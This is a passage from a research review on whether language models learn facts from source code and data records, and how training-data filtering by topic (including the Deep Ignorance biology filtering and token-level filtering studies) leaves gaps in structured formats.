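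*Compile by Training* (2026), by contrast, describes a system that takes a written description of a task, has larger models generate example inputs and outputs, and trains a small set of added weights on those examples. Cook and colleagues' results suggest that a suitably prepared model could sometimes learn the task from the description alone, at least if the description is a program.

Cook and colleagues also described the programs in English. They described Blaankle, for instance, as a program that doubles its input and returns the absolute value of the result. Models trained on these descriptions solved fewer word problems than models trained on the code, even though the problems were in English. The gap was smaller for larger models. The researchers suggest that code worked better because English is wordier and more ambiguous, or because models have had more practice at reasoning from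 code.

This is a rare case in which a model learns more from a structured form than from prose. The advantage probably doesn't extend to simple facts, because a sentence like "The capital of Ostrenna is Velimar" is already as clear as any code, whereas a sentence describing a program with ten steps and two conditions is hard to follow.

The programs in these experiments also came with some English, since each appeared as the reply to a request, such as one for a Python function with that name. The researchers worded the request in 20 ways, and this variety was essential, even though the code stayed the same. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise found that varied text around a fact makes it easier to extract. A file in a real repository doesn't come with 20 different requests, though other files may call its functions in many ways.

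Models were still less reliable with programs they had learned in training than with programs in the prompt. The same was true of most of the facts in earlier experiments.

### Rules that no line of code states

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, reversed the problem. Their models saw a function run many times but never saw its source code. A typical training example was a short Python file:

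```python
from functions import rkadzu
print(rkadzu(19))
```

The model had to reply "6". The rule here is to divide by 3 and round down, but no single example reveals it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 96,000 examples covering 19 simple functions, each with a random six-letter name. On average, the model saw each function with each input about 13 times.

They then asked the model what each function computes. In one test, it had to write the definition as a Python expression. In another, it had to pick the right English description from five options, such as "Multiplies the input by 3/2". Neither test required it to describe a function in its own words, and choosing from a list is easier than producing an answer, as Davidson and colleagues found with invented facts.

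GPT-3.5 beat the baselines on all of these tests, and it could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions. Its success varied oddly from one function to the next:

- It defined "subtract 1" correctly about 65% of the time.
- It showed no sign of being able to define "add 5". It often answered "add 1", "add 2" or "add 3" instead, so it seemed to have learned that the function adds a small number, but not which one.
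- It struggled with rules that combine two operations, such as multiplying by −5 and adding 3.
- When a function's random name began with "py", it sometimes replied with the sort of message that Python prints for a function stored in memory.

Treutlein and colleagues can't fully explain the difference between "subtract 1" and "add 5", and they warn that results for single functions are noisy. In a separate run with larger numbers, the model did well even on "add 883". It is unlikely to have seen many examples of that function before, so familiarity can't fully explain its successes.

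The model could also give an input that would produce a stated output, although it was trained only in the forward direction. It probably avoided the reversal curse because inverting a rule such as "subtract 1" takes only simple arithmetic.

Combining functions was harder. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points when it had to apply one function to the result of another, and by 20 when it had to add or subtract two functions' outputs. Its training had included such combinations with eight of the other functions.

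Unusually, the model did better after training on the examples than with examples in its prompt. The comparison was uneven, because the prompt held at most 200 examples, while about 5,000 training examples were relevant to a typical question. The researchers also didn't let the model reason before answering, which would probably have helped most when the examples were in the prompt.

Another task used questions closer to everyday English. The training data consisted of Python programs that flip simulated coins, some biased. The researchers then asked the models whether a coin was more likely to land heads, or how much to bet on it. GPT-4 did well on these questions, and GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on most of them. Neither was good at giving the exact probability, and both had learned the wrong one. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they predicted heads with a probability above 90%.

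Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way, because real cases would need much more complex inferences. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models took, so newer models may well find hidden rules more reliably.

### Constants: what researchers have tested

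No published experiment seems to have taught a model invented values through source code alone and then asked for them in ordinary questions. The closest is Parity Learning, another task from *Connecting the Dots*. It used eight variables with random names, which the training programs imported from a file called "constants". Each variable was 0 or 1, but no program revealed any value directly. Each program added up four to six variables and printed 0 if the total was even and 1 if it was odd.

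One such result isn't enough to determine the variables' values. If three variables add up to an odd number, four sets of values are still possible, so the model has to combine many examples. After 32,000 examples, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the questions were in English ("What is the value of X2?"), but they followed a line of code importing the variable.

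This was harder than learning a boiling point from code in that the model never saw the values written down. But it was much easier in other ways, because there were only eight values to learn, each with two options, and every variable appeared in thousands of examples. A boiling point could be almost any number and might appear in only one line of a single file.

Models store some of the values in code. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that code models memorise licence texts and "data carriers", which are pieces of code that mainly hold data, more often than program logic or documentation. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that models memorised licences most often, probably because so many repositories include the same ones, but also memorised some data structures and unique snippets. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code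 Language Models* (2026) found that a model can reproduce the logic of a function from its training data using quite different code. All three studies gave the models code and examined the code they wrote in return, so they measured storage rather than extraction.

Other researchers have asked questions in English about real software without supplying the code. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-QA-Bench*, wrote questions about ten well-known Python projects, such as Django, a framework for building websites. They tested four models under three conditions: without the code, with the code but no comments or documentation, and with everything. The average scores, out of 1, were:

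| Questions | No code | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 that the code can answer | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 100 based on the documentation | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The models clearly retained a good deal of information about these projects. Another model graded each answer for accuracy, completeness and specificity, so a detailed but wrong answer could still earn points, and a score of 0.50 doesn't mean that half the answers were right. Without the code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 3.5 out of 5 for specificity on the documentation questions but only 2.4 for accuracy.

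Zhang and colleagues suggest that details of the code are harder to remember than what the documentation covers. That could explain why the models, when answering without the code, did worse on the first set of questions, but the two sets also differ in how the researchers produced the answers. Nobody knows where the models learned what they remembered, which for Django could have been manuals, tutorials or forum posts as well as source code. Most of the questions asked how the software works or why its developers built it that way, so they barely test recall of single values.

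For a less famous project, a model probably remembers very little. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) calls a model's memory a poor basis for answering questions about a specific repository, such as where the code uses a configuration value. *Repository-Aware File Path Retrieval via Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on one repository so that it can name the right files without searching for them, though a model could name the file that contains a value without knowing the value.

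Facts often fail to carry over even between two kinds of English request, which is a further reason to doubt that they carry over easily from code. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, using six request formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank. Once a model can give a fact in one format and can generally answer in another, we might expect it to give the fact in both. In 47.9% of the cases that tested this, it didn't do so by the expected point in training. None of these formats was code, nor were any of the request formats that Jang and colleagues taught their models separately from the facts.

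### Comments and names put prose beside the value

Few constants appear in code without any explanation. Take an invented liquid, ostrennol, that boils at 143.6 °C. A programmer could record this in several ways:

| Code | Words beside the value |
|---|---|
| `K7 = 143.6  # Ostrennol boils at 143.6 °C` | The whole fact as a sentence |
| `OSTRENNOL_BOILING_POINT_C = 143.6` | The liquid, the property and the unit |
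| `bp["ostrennol"] = 143.6` | The liquid and an abbreviation |
| `K7 = 143.6` | None |

The text after the # sign is a comment, which Python ignores when it runs the program. A docstring, which does a similar job, is a description at the top of a function or file, usually in plain English. The line with the comment contains an ordinary sentence about ostrennol, so if a model trained on that line later answers a question about the boiling point, this doesn't show whether models can learn facts from code alone.

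A descriptive variable name is almost as helpful, because it puts the liquid and the property right before the value, in the same order as a triple. The experiments with triples therefore suggest that a model could learn to answer questions from a line of code like this if it saw the line often enough.

The abbreviation "bp" is less clear, but a model could infer its meaning from other entries. If the same file lists water at 100 and ethanol at 78.4, those values strongly suggest "boiling point" to a model that has already learned them elsewhere. Wu and colleagues' model similarly learned the meaning of the marker [X] from a few ordinary questions. The line `K7 = 143.6` is much harder to interpret because it doesn't even name the liquid.

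Several studies confirm that models rely heavily on names when they read code. *When Names Disappear* (2025) compares summaries of the same code with and without meaningful names. A model explained what the code was for when the names were meaningful, but only described it line by line when they weren't, although the program still worked the same way. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites earlier work in which misleading names did more harm than random ones. In its own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 often kept wrong but plausible names when it rewrote scrambled code. All these studies put the code in the prompt, so we can only infer that names matter as much when a model learns from code in training.

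Names matter less for procedures than for values. Cook and colleagues gave their functions nonsense names, and models still learned what some of the functions did, because the models had already learned what `+` and `abs` mean. Without a label, a number like 143.6 could be a boiling point, a price or a weight.

It is hard to find a real fact that a model has seen purely as code, because the names in code are often descriptive. Zhang and colleagues removed all comments and documentation from their ten projects but kept the names, and they point out that a reader can still tell what a function called `validate_email_format` does. They suggest replacing the names with meaningless ones to measure how much they contribute, but they didn't run that test. Experiments with data formats can have the same problem. The JSON records that Jan and colleagues used in fine-tuning included the original fact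 alongside the separate fields for places, dates and people.

Even an unlabelled constant may get its meaning from the way other code uses it. Suppose another file contains these lines:

```python
if ostrennol.temperature > K7:
    ostrennol.state = "gas"
```

Together with `K7 = 143.6`, they imply the boiling point, although neither file mentions boiling. A model would have to combine two pieces of code that it may have read far apart in training to answer a question about it. The models in *Connecting the Dots* did something comparable, but from thousands of examples about a handful of variables. Whether a model could do it from two files is unknown.

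## Filtering training data by topic and what it leaves behind

A developer who wants a model to know nothing about a subject can remove documents about it before training. Most leading AI companies do some of this filtering as a safety measure, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). A typical filter searches each document for certain words, or uses a classifier to score it by topic, and then keeps or discards the whole document.

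In text-only filtering, a developer removes prose about a subject but doesn't examine tables, data files or code. How much this gap matters depends on how many facts the model sees in those formats and whether it can answer questions from them.

### How tables and records get into training data

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the 23.8 trillion tokens that the company used to train Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters:

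| Source | Share of training tokens | Average passes through the material |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 35.5% | 2.3 |
| English web pages | 35.0% | 1.5 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 23.9% | 2.1 |
| Web pages in other languages | 5.0% | 0.7 |
| Other | 0.7% | 0.8 |

The breakdown has no separate figure for tables or data files, but they can enter through any of the three largest sources.

Code repositories usually contain data files as well as programs. Reflection removed tables of numbers, repetitive files and files with too small a share of letters, and it cut back on configuration and markup files. These rules target material that isn't worth learning, whatever its subject. They would probably remove a log of sensor readings but might keep a list of countries and capitals, which is mostly letters.

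Reflection also kept only one copy of identical files, so a dataset that thousands of programmers have copied into their repositories appears only once in the training data. The company also deleted saved outputs from notebooks, which store code and its outputs together. Bordt and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 could recite the opening rows of some datasets because it had seen such outputs in training. A model trained on data cleaned in this way may recite fewer of these rows.

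Many of Beam's training documents were PDF files, and the software that converted them to text preserved their tables. On web pages, whether tables survive depends on the extractor, the program that separates a page's text from its menus and layout. Reflection wrote its own because open-source extractors often corrupt or drop mathematics and code. Common rules for judging the quality of web text can also remove a lot of unusual material, and would have thrown out 80–88% of the tokens on the technical web pages that Reflection kept.

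Some collections of Wikipedia text, unlike FineWiki, have no tables. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reprints some Wikipedia articles from its training data that show what can go missing. In an article about a 2020 college basketball tournament, the heading "Schedule" is followed only by a note about the rankings. Another article introduces examples of combined antibiotics but lists none.

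A model trained on such text loses many facts, since more than a quarter of the facts Wang and colleagues extracted from Wikipedia came from tables and infoboxes. Some database facts reach models as sentences, as in the KELM collection made from Wikidata. A prose filter can check these like any other sentences, so the gap in text-only filtering is in facts that stay in their original records.

### Filtering biology out of 550 billion tokens

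O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a developer could publish a model's weights without giving away knowledge of dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. They used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless facts, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Their filter had two stages:

- A word list flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. A language model had collected the terms from 15,231 research papers on the subject.
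- A classifier then read the flagged documents in chunks and rejected a document if any chunk scored above a threshold. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 documents, some about the subject and some not.

About 92% of the web documents passed the word list, so only the remaining 8% went to the classifier. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

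The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more science and more exercises. In some versions, the word list alone decided what to remove. In others, the classifier could rescue documents that the list had flagged. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, choices shown | WMDP-Bio, choices hidden | Average of four general tests |
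|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list only, with the classifier added in the final phase | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

Guessing gives 25% on both versions of WMDP-Bio. In the version with hidden choices, O'Brien and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each of the four answers without showing it the others. The filtered models scored about 25% on this version, and 9 or 10 points higher than chance when they were shown the choices. The researchers had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, but weaker clues may remain, so the extra points could reflect either knowledge or guessing from those clues.

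Filtering did not clearly lower scores on the general tests, which covered academic subjects, everyday reasoning and reading. Most of the apparent improvement in the last two rows comes from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

One of the study's checks gives some evidence on whether the filtered model had stored facts that it couldn't extract. The researchers gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice on 98,764 documents of multiple-choice questions about other subjects. On the questions with visible choices, the filtered model rose from 33.9% to 35.8% and the unfiltered one from 43.6% to 45.6%. If the filtered model had stored many such facts, practice should have raised its score more than this. The check is not conclusive, because both models had already seen billions of tokens of exercises, which may already have given them all the benefit that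 practice could.

The filtered models also learned the subject slowly when the researchers later trained them on up to 305 million tokens about it. But they could still use information about the subject from a passage in the prompt.

### No code repositories and no test by format

*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering can remove knowledge of a subject, but much weaker evidence about data files, because the models trained on hardly any. Their main corpus was English web text. Half of the final phase of training was also web text, and the rest was scientific papers, exercises, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, with no collection of code repositories or data files.

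The word list ran on every document, so a web page with a table could trigger it as easily as an essay. We therefore can't tell from the near-chance scores what would have happened if the researchers had filtered only the prose and kept a large set of records.

Nearly all the expert-labelled examples for the classifier were scientific papers, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that it would do badly on other kinds of text. So they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added web documents that another model had labelled. But they didn't test the classifier on tables or code separately, or measure how much of the remaining knowledge came from each format.

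The vast majority of the documents removed came from scientific papers and web pages. The filter also removed a lot of harmless material. On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the documents about the subject, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. Even the version with a classifier removed a news story about oil prices, a question about protecting C# code from copying, and the basketball article with the missing schedule. The news story and the basketball article were probably removed because they mention the COVID-19 pandemic.

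Such errors are a drawback of extending a filter to data files. If one row in a file of 100,000 rows is about the unwanted subject, a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that row or discard the other 99,999 with it.

### Removing passages instead of documents

Rathi and Radford avoided this choice by filtering individual tokens. They wanted to train models that knew little about medicine but still knew biology. In the sentence "The capital of Ostrenna is Velimar, where two rivers meet," a token filter could target "Velimar" and keep everything else.

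Filtering was tried in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the unwanted tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a special marker, so the model can't read them. Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from the unwanted tokens when it predicts the words that follow.

Labelling tokens by hand would take far too long, so the researchers used 600 features of an existing model, Gemma 2, that respond to medical language. A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that a person can describe in words. The researchers labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it on the whole corpus. The classifier used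 the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" can refer to an illness or to a computer program.

To measure the effect, they compared each filtered model with unfiltered ones that predicted medical text equally well:

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered

Here C is the amount of computation each model needed to reach the same loss. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. This means the model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods.

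The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Short passages matter because a model can learn from them even when the rest of the document is unrelated. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which was trained on English documents but picked up some basic French from the few that contained a phrase or two of it.

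Token filtering is attractive for structured data because it could delete a single row and keep the rest of the file. However, it is unclear how well the filter would find that row. The classifier learned from academic texts and educational web pages, where the surrounding words help identify the topic. A row like `Ostrenna,Velimar` provides much less context. A developer who already knows which names to remove could search for them instead.

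### Removing the Persian evidence for 500 facts

None of these filtering studies removed a fact in one form and left it in another. Oji, Braun and colleagues did something close to this with two languages in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026). They continued training a model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian after it had been trained on 187 billion tokens, most of them English text. From some versions of the Persian text, they removed evidence for 500 chosen facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. They then tested whether the model could still give those facts in Persian.

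In the test, the model had to complete Persian sentences with one of five possible answers. In the harder version, all five were plausible. For a capital city, the wrong answers could include the country's largest other city or a neighbouring capital. The percentages of correct answers on this version were:

| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
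| None (the original English model) | – | 26.0 |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6 |
| Without sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0 |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.5% | 32.4 |
| With neutral sentences in place of those that name the subject | 8.1% | 28.0 |
| Without random sentences that name no subject or answer | 7.8% | 47.2 |

Removing only the sentences that contained both names lowered the score by less than 7 points. The researchers suspect that the model pieced facts together across sentences. For example, an article might name Einstein in one sentence and Princeton in the next. Removing every sentence about the subject lowered the score about twice as much.

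This drop didn't come from training on less text, because the random removal took out nearly as much Persian as the removal of subjects and the score didn't fall. Without this control, we couldn't tell whether the model had lost the facts or learned less Persian.

The version with neutral sentences, which kept the subject's name but gave no useful information about it, had the lowest score, although it was not necessarily the best at removing facts. Oji and colleagues suggest that these sentences taught the model an empty association with the name, or that so much repetition harmed the model. Their main condition is plain removal of the subject.

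The English text filled some of the gap, but most of the model's knowledge did not cross from English to Persian. After every sentence about the subject was removed, the model gave the right Persian answer for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of the facts it didn't know. The original English model, which had read no Persian, showed almost no such difference (27.5% and 24.1%).

Accuracy varied greatly with how often the English text mentioned a subject. It was close to chance for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and reached 46–51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Persian historical figures and other subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of only 284 English mentions, and facts about them hardly transferred.

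An experiment on text-only filtering could copy this design, with records replacing English and prose replacing Persian. One model would train on everything. Others would train with the records but without the sentences that state the chosen facts, or without every sentence about the subjects of those facts. Another would train without the records as well, to show how much they contribute. The last would train with random prose removed, to control for the smaller corpus. The researchers would then ask every model ordinary questions about the chosen facts.

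The Persian figures are only a rough guide to what such an experiment would find. The model saw a huge amount of varied English text about the most famous subjects, which a set of records can't match. This suggests that less knowledge would cross from records to prose. But "Ostrenna" is spelled the same in a record and in a question, while names look different in Persian and English because the scripts differ, which suggests that more would cross. The model was also small, with 572 million parameters.

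### Documents that help without stating the fact

A filter that removes statements of a fact works only if the model learned the fact from those statements. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the documents that most affect a model's answers. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the 365 million web passages in C4 and traced its answers on 5,415 facts.

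Their method, TrackStar, compares the change that a training passage would make to the model's weights with the change that would make the right answer more likely. If g(d) is the first change and g(q) the second, the influence of passage d on question q is

I(d, q) = g(d) · g(q) / (‖g(d)‖ ‖g(q)‖)

The score is 1 when both changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The full method also adjusts the changes so that features common to all passages or all questions don't dominate.

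The researchers checked the results by training the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose. They averaged this over the top ten passages for each fact:

| How the passages were chosen | Rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| BM25, a standard keyword search | 0.83 |
| TrackStar | 2.11 |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had a larger effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar retrieved also had a larger effect, raising the probability by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 for sentences known to state the fact.

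Many influential passages instead made the answer easier to guess. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye had died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who had campaigned on Ethiopian politics, so the model may have guessed the city from the name.

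Statements of facts may still matter despite these results. The extra training step came after the model had finished training, when its recall of a well-learned fact had little room to improve. For facts of moderate frequency, close to 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact. The influential passages also matched the stated facts more closely as models became larger and trained for longer.

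In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) looked for documents from which a model might have learned a particular fact, such as those that mention both France and Paris. They edited these documents and repeated that part of the training. Their results support earlier evidence that such documents help a model learn facts, but existing methods of finding the relevant documents did not fully explain what the model could do.

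Some facts can be inferred from others that a filter leaves in the training data. If a developer removes every statement of a person's native language, the model may still get it right because it can infer the language from the person's birthplace. A correct answer would then not be evidence that the fact leaked in through data files. A correct answer about the capital of Ostrenna would be, because nothing else in the training data points to Velimar.

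### Three records or 300

Suppose a developer removes every sentence about Ostrenna, but this record remains in the code collection:

```
{"country": "Ostrenna", "capital": "Velimar"}
```

No experiment has tested whether the model will be able to name the capital of Ostrenna, but the results so far support a rough prediction for 3 copies of the record and for 300.

The first thing to establish is how often the model would see it. If all 300 copies are in identical files, a developer who removes duplicates as Reflection did will keep only one. Suppose instead that every copy is in a different file and that the model trains on the same mixture as Beam. It would then pass over the code about 2.3 times, in a total of 23.8 trillion tokens:

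| Copies of the record | Exposures | Average gap between exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 7 | 3.4 trillion tokens |
| 300 | about 700 | 34 billion tokens |

Chang, Park and colleagues estimate that a model can learn a fact from repeated copies only if the gap between them is at most about 100 billion tokens, or about 3 billion with smaller training steps. With three copies, the gap is far longer than either estimate, so the model would almost certainly forget the record between copies. With 300 copies, the gap falls between the two estimates, so the model might or might not learn it.

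Research on Wikipedia also suggests that the number of copies matters a lot. Gottesman and colleagues trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia alone and counted the chunks of text that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each question. Their models answered 66% of the questions about pairs of names that often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 of these chunks, but size made little difference for rarer facts. Those 100 chunks were varied prose in a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens, so 300 identical records among trillions of tokens would be a much weaker source.

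The Persian results are less encouraging for recall, since facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions hardly transferred to Persian. But that model was tiny by current standards, and larger models learn more from each exposure.

If the model does store the record, several findings suggest that it could answer a question from it. Unlike a long CSV row, the record labels the answer and gives the model only the country's name to predict it from. The model has also read about hundreds of real countries in both records and prose, which should help it connect the two. Practice with several request forms helped Jang and colleagues' models in a similar way. Misra and colleagues' larger T5 could answer questions about over 40% of the triples it had learned.

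The main reason for doubt is the fixed wording, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed under that condition. A two-field record avoids one cause of that failure but still states the fact in only one way.

For a model that has seen 300 copies, the predictions differ by request:

| Request | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Complete the record after `"capital":` | The most likely to succeed |
| Is Velimar the capital of Ostrenna? | Could succeed even if the open question fails |
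| What is the capital of Ostrenna? | Uncertain |
| Which country has Velimar as its capital? | Probably fails |

The second prediction follows from Davidson and colleagues' finding that models recognise facts before they can produce them. The last follows from the reversal curse, because every copy puts the country first.

With three copies, all four requests would probably fail, and a text-only filter would work only by luck. The developer has no good way to know in advance how many copies there are without searching the data files, which is easier than filtering prose. When Gottesman and colleagues searched Wikipedia for names and aliases, ignoring case, as few as 27% of the passages they retrieved were about the right subject. The Ostrenna record contains both full names, so searching for both together would find all 300 copies. The developer could then delete those records and keep everything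 else in the files.
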